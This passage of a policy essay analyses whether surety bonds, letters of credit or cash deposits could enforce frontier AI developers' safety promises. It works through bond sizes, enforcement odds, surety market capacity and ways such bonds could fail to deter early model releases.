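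Anthropic would have forfeited a bond in February only if the bond treated any weakening of the policy as a default. So the company would most likely have lawfully amended the promise first and kept its money.

Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. It argues that if one developer pauses while others with weaker safeguards continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. If the old promise had been bonded, Anthropic would have lost money for acting on that argument. This objection is weaker if every rival must bond the same promise, as coal operators must, although a national law might not reach foreign developers.

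Small amendments can matter as well. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it. The July version excludes cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic logged the change publicly and explained that the threshold had been hard to define, so we need not assume it was avoiding anything. But a regulator holding a bond would want to approve such a change in advance.

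The regulator would also have to specify which document the bond covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If a bond referred only to "the developer's safety framework", the regulator and the developer could end up disputing which document it covers.

### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the vagueness seems avoidable.

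All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing, and often left unclear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. They also noted that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

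These scores don't measure how many commitments could be bonded. A framework can lose marks for omitting a topic even if it is quite precise about the rest, and the scoring involved judgment. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, a surety reading these documents would have trouble identifying what it was supposed to guarantee.

A few commitments are precise. Under xAI's framework, one of those METR compared, the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check both figures. But a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass, so a bond on this promise would give xAI a reason to stay below half but not to go much lower.

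Projects with deadlines may be a better compromise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished the system on October 6, almost three months early. Like a construction milestone, the project had a defined product, a deadline and a test of whether the product worked.

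But Anthropic graded its own work, and a bond would require an independent inspector. Anthropic had also been only moderately confident of succeeding, since this was a research problem. With money at stake, developers would probably set easier goals.

### Punishing a breach that nobody can repair

If a developer releases a model that it promised to hold back, a surety cannot hire another firm to reverse the release. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access, but that does not undo what people have already done with it. If the developer has published the weights, other people will have copies.

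A legislature could still require the developer to post a bond and forfeit a fixed sum if it releases a model too early, even if the release harms nobody. Rhode Island required such a bond from the railroad that missed its deadline.

This reply is convincing for promises whose breach is easy to prove, but much less so for a vague promise to pause. Suppose skipping a pause is worth $500 million to a developer. If the regulator has an 80 percent chance of proving the breach, a bond of just over $625 million is enough. If experts can argue for years about whether the model crossed the threshold, and the chance of proving a breach falls to 10 percent, the bond has to exceed $5 billion.

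A bonded threshold could also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities. If a developer must stop work or forfeit money when its own tests find such an ability, it has a reason to run weaker tests or interpret the results generously. The bond would be safer if it secured the steps before the decision to stop. The developer would forfeit money if it failed to run the agreed tests, withheld the results from an evaluator, or released the model before a waiting period ended. A regulator could then decide whether to order a longer pause, and the developer would forfeit the bond if it disobeyed. Because the order would be written and dated, disobedience would be much easier to prove than a misjudged threshold.

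Under this approach, a developer could follow every step and still release a dangerous model if the regulator failed to act.

Anthropic has described one pause that would be fairly easy to bond. Lotz reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait has a definite end, and an inspector could check it against the company's computer logs. The parties would only have to agree beforehand on which models count, perhaps by covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

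## A worked example of an AI safety bond

A promise to pass a security audit before releasing a model is one of the easier AI safety commitments to bond. Suppose a developer promises not to deploy any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power until an independent firm, chosen by the regulator, has tried and failed to steal the model's weights. The developer forfeits a fixed sum if it offers the model to anyone outside the company before the firm has issued a certificate, even if nobody steals anything.

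The promise leaves a gap between training and sale. Thieves can steal a model as soon as the developer has trained it, and the developer may use it internally for months before selling it. A stricter promise would require the audit before training ends. But customers can see when a model goes on sale, so the looser promise is easier to enforce.

### What a quarter's head start is worth

The developer in this example is hypothetical. Its quarterly revenue is $17 billion, rounded from the $16.96 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

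Suppose the developer has finished training a model, but the security work will take another three months. If the developer deploys the model without waiting, it can sell the model for an extra quarter. Assume the new model adds 20 percent to revenue, or $3.4 billion a quarter, and that half of this pays for the computing power to run it. The gain from deploying early is then $1.7 billion. The developer still does the security work later, so it saves no money on that work.

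Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough check on the 20 percent. Its run-rate revenue, about a month of sales scaled up to a full year, rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). If it rose at that rate for three months and one new model accounted for half the increase, that model would add $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter. The true gain could easily be half or double that, because the estimate relies on one month of growth and outsiders can't tell how much of it came from any one model.

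### How large the bond has to be

The regulator should be able to prove this breach fairly easily, since the release date is public and the audit firm either issued a certificate or didn't. The developer could still argue that the model fell below the computing threshold, or that a trial with a few customers wasn't a deployment. If the regulator has an 80 percent chance of proving the breach and the developer itself bears the whole loss, the bond must exceed $1.7 billion ÷ 0.8, or about $2.1 billion.

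| Chance that the regulator proves the breach | New model adds 10% to revenue | New model adds 20% | New model adds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 40% | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 10% | $8.5 billion | $17 billion | $34 billion |

A bond of $2.5 billion would leave a small margin for error and roughly allow for two years of litigation, during which the developer might earn 8 percent a year on money it hadn't yet paid.

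The bottom row might apply to a vaguer promise, such as one that depended on whether experts considered the model dangerous. The bond would then have to exceed $17 billion, one quarter's revenue.

Existing fines are far smaller than the gain. This developer takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every eight minutes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and a court counted every day of the quarter, the fine could reach $92 million, about 5 percent of the gain. Even ignoring an emergency order for the whole quarter would cost at most $920 million per violation.

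### Four ways to post $2.5 billion

AI safety bonds have no market price, so the comparison below uses rates from construction and coal. It assumes a bank charges 1 percent a year for a letter of credit and a surety charges 2 percent. The surety also requires collateral worth 15 percent of the bond, which Cohn considered favorable terms for a coal company in 2016. The comparison also assumes that money held as cash or collateral earns 4 percent, while the developer could earn 8 percent by investing that money in its business.

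| Form | Yearly cost | Collateral | Collectable if the developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | $100 million | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Letter of credit | $25 million | None for a strong borrower, up to $2.5 billion for a weak one | $2.5 billion from the bank |
| Surety bond | $65 million | $375 million | Up to $2.5 billion from the surety, after any dispute |
| Self-bond | Almost nothing | None | $410 million in a pessimistic case, possibly nothing |

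The self-bond figure uses the coal states' priority claims, which came to 16.5 percent of the self-bonds. That percentage is the most the states could have collected ahead of other creditors in a liquidation, not a recovery rate. The liquidations never happened, and the states kept lower-ranking claims for the rest.

An AI regulator might recover less than the coal states. In an American liquidation, the Bankruptcy Code generally pays ordinary creditors before it pays fines and forfeitures that don't compensate for an actual loss. A coal state could point to the cost of filling a pit, while an AI regulator might have no loss to show. The ordinary creditors would probably include suppliers of computing power with very large claims. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and lease payments due in the year after September 2026, some of which it must pay even if it uses less capacity,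 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

The letter of credit looks like the best bargain for a financially strong developer. The bank could pay within days once the regulator presented proof of the release date and the audit firm's statement that it had issued no certificate, and the developer could dispute the computing threshold afterward. Paying before a dispute is settled would be much riskier for a promise that takes judgment to apply, because the regulator could collect $2.5 billion and later lose the dispute.

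The letter has to be renewed, and the bank may refuse to renew it when the developer gets into trouble. The regulator could copy the rule for nuclear surety bonds, under which a guarantor that wants to withdraw must pay the full sum into a trust unless the operator finds a replacement. A bank would probably charge more than 1 percent on those terms.

A rich developer could post cash instead of depending on a bank. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and the sale raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A $2.5 billion deposit would have taken less than 2 percent of the $131 billion. The yearly cost of $100 million is about half a day's revenue for the developer in the example.

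### Could sureties carry it?

Sureties could probably share one bond of this size. American property and casualty insurers, which include most large sureties, held a surplus (assets beyond what they expect to owe) of about $1.2 trillion in 2025, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability*. But that surplus also has to cover claims from the owners of houses, cars and factories after a bad year, and surety is a small part of the business.

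SFAA's *Quarterly Countrywide Surety Top 100 Writers* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, reports that the hundred largest surety groups took in $8.84 billion of premiums in the first nine months of 2025. Their losses came to about $1.7 billion, at a loss ratio of 20.7 percent. Risk & Insurance reports that American sureties earned roughly $2.35 billion from underwriting in 2024. A single $2.5 billion forfeiture would have exceeded either those losses or those earnings.

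Few sureties could guarantee the whole bond alone. The Treasury Department limits the size of the federal bond an approved surety can carry by itself, normally to a tenth of the surety's capital and surplus. ACE American's limit was $494 million in U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024), so the bond would need six sureties with that limit. Some sureties have higher limits. Liberty Mutual's was already $1.15 billion in 2013, according to NASBP's *U.S. Treasury List Changes*.

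The U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026) also allows a surety to exceed its limit if other sureties or reinsurers cover the excess. These limits apply to federal bonds, but a state could adopt them for its own bonds.

Five developers with bonds of this size would need $12.5 billion of guarantees, more than sureties collect in premiums in a year.

At a premium of $50 million a year, a surety would need 50 years to earn back the loss from one forfeiture. It would therefore depend almost entirely on the developer's ability to repay it, and would prefer to guarantee the companies that could most easily post cash. A weaker developer would probably have to pledge much more than 15 percent.

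### Three ways the bond could fail

If revenue triples to $51 billion a quarter and the bond stays at $2.5 billion, the gain from deploying early rises to $5.1 billion. With an 80 percent chance that a breach is proved, the expected loss is still only $2 billion, so the developer would profit from breaking its promise.

This could happen before a legislature had time to change the amount. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that rate it would triple in about nine months. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier.

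**Funding stops just when the regulator requires a larger bond.** Suppose the next model requires a $5 billion bond, and investors stop funding the developer before it has posted the extra $2.5 billion. The developer has $5 billion of free cash and owes $70.7 billion for computing power over the next year. If its revenue stays at Anthropic's third-quarter level, it will take in $67.8 billion. That leaves about $2.1 billion before paying staff, so it can't cover the increase.

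The regulator can block the new model while the developer goes on selling its old ones. Wyoming lacked that advantage with its coal companies, because stopping a mine cuts off the income that pays for reclamation. But the developer may see the new model as its only chance of survival. If the company would be worth $50 billion after a successful launch and nothing otherwise, and launching early raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points, its owners gain $10 billion on average by launching early, which neither bond would outweigh.

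**Several developers breach together.** The $1.7 billion estimate assumed that rivals would keep their promises. If one of them releases its model early, a developer that waits may also lose existing customers. Suppose waiting would cost it another $1.7 billion. The gain from breaking the promise then doubles to $3.4 billion, well above the expected loss of $2 billion.

A bond that deters every developer while all of them comply can therefore stop deterring any of them once one breaks its promise. The regulator may also be reluctant to take $2.5 billion from each of five companies in the same month, especially if the government regards them as important to national security. If this reluctance lowers the chance of forfeiture to 40 percent, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, and breaking the promise is profitable even without pressure from rivals.

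### Terms that would help

Four changes to the bond would partly address these problems. The cash costs below assume the same 4 percent difference between what the trust earns and what the developer could earn itself.

| Term | What it changes | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The bond equals 15% of quarterly revenue | It rises to about $7.7 billion if revenue triples | About $310 million a year, up from $100 million |
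| The developer posts any increase before it starts training | The regulator has the money before funding dries up | $50 million if it posts $2.5 billion six months earlier |
| A weaker promise applies only to models whose training starts after the regulator approves the change | The developer can't amend its way out of a promise when a model is ready | $1.7 billion if a badly drawn threshold delays a harmless model for a quarter |
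| The regulator returns 60% after the audit and 40% a year later | $1 billion stays at stake while customers use the model | $40 million for each model |

Revenue is an imperfect index because accounts come out late. A bond based on Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have been $1.7 billion, below the $2.1 billion needed in the third quarter. Run-rate revenue is more current, but EconoTimes points out that Anthropic calculates it from internal data that outsiders have not verified. The regulator could use run-rate revenue to set a provisional amount and correct it once the accounts were published. The bond would also need a minimum, since a new company with no revenue could still train a dangerous model.

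Collecting the increase before training works for the same reason as requiring a bond before a mine opens. The developer still has investors' money and wants permission to begin. Collecting it early protects the bond money, but it doesn't deter owners who would lose everything by waiting.

The limit on amendments is the term most likely to do harm, because a threshold based on computing power will sometimes cover a harmless model, and the audit may test for an attack that no longer matters. A neutral panel could grant exceptions within perhaps 14 days and publish its reasons. Developers would have a strong incentive to send the panel many requests, because each day of waiting costs about $18 million. The audit firm would face similar pressure, so the developer shouldn't choose it or control its fee.

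Holding back 40 percent after the audit discourages the developer from switching off an expensive safeguard as soon as it has passed. The regulator is less likely to notice a disabled safeguard than an early release. If the chance of proving that a safeguard was disabled is 40 percent, the remaining $1 billion can deter the developer from switching off safeguards that cost up to $400 million a year. A developer that released a model every quarter would have about $4 billion tied up in these holdbacks, in addition to the bond for its next model. The holdbacks would cost it $160 million a year.

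None of these terms stops a race once it has begun. Doubling the bond to $5 billion would raise the expected loss to $4 billion, more than the $3.4 billion gain from joining the race, but it would cost another $100 million a year. The original $2.5 billion bond would be enough if the regulator could order the model off the market within a month. The developer would then gain only about a third as much from an early release, or roughly $1.1 billion even if rivals broke their promises. The regulator would need legal power and staff to act that quickly, and businesses that had started using the model would lose access to it.

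### When a developer would rather pay

A rich developer may treat the bond as a price worth paying. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A $2.5 billion bond is less than 0.2 percent of that. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan built around AI models that help create better models, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. If releasing a model early raised such a company's value by just 1 percent, the gain would be $15 billion, and the bond would have to exceed $18.75 billion to deter an early release. A regulator could hardly measure that gain in advance.

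Putting a price on the breach could even make it more acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centers that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for a service. A large company may not respond as parents did, but its directors might find it easier to defend a $2.5 billion expense than a broken safety promise.

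This bond is based on what the developer gains from early release, so a developer's willingness to forfeit it shows only that early release is worth a lot to the developer. Some economists would see nothing wrong with forfeiting the bond if early release did more good than harm, but that argument requires a bond based on the harm.

The law should therefore state that forfeiting the bond doesn't entitle the developer to deploy the model. The developer would still have to withdraw it and post a new bond before releasing another model. If it kept the model on sale, it could forfeit another $2.5 billion each month. Over a quarter, it would risk $7.5 billion, an expected loss of $6 billion assuming the same chance of proof.

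Even this falls short of a $15 billion gain. If a developer believes it is competing for that much, the regulator would have to rely on its power to stop the release and on penalties for whoever decides to release. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms for willfully defying an emergency order would be harder for a chief executive to treat as a business expense.
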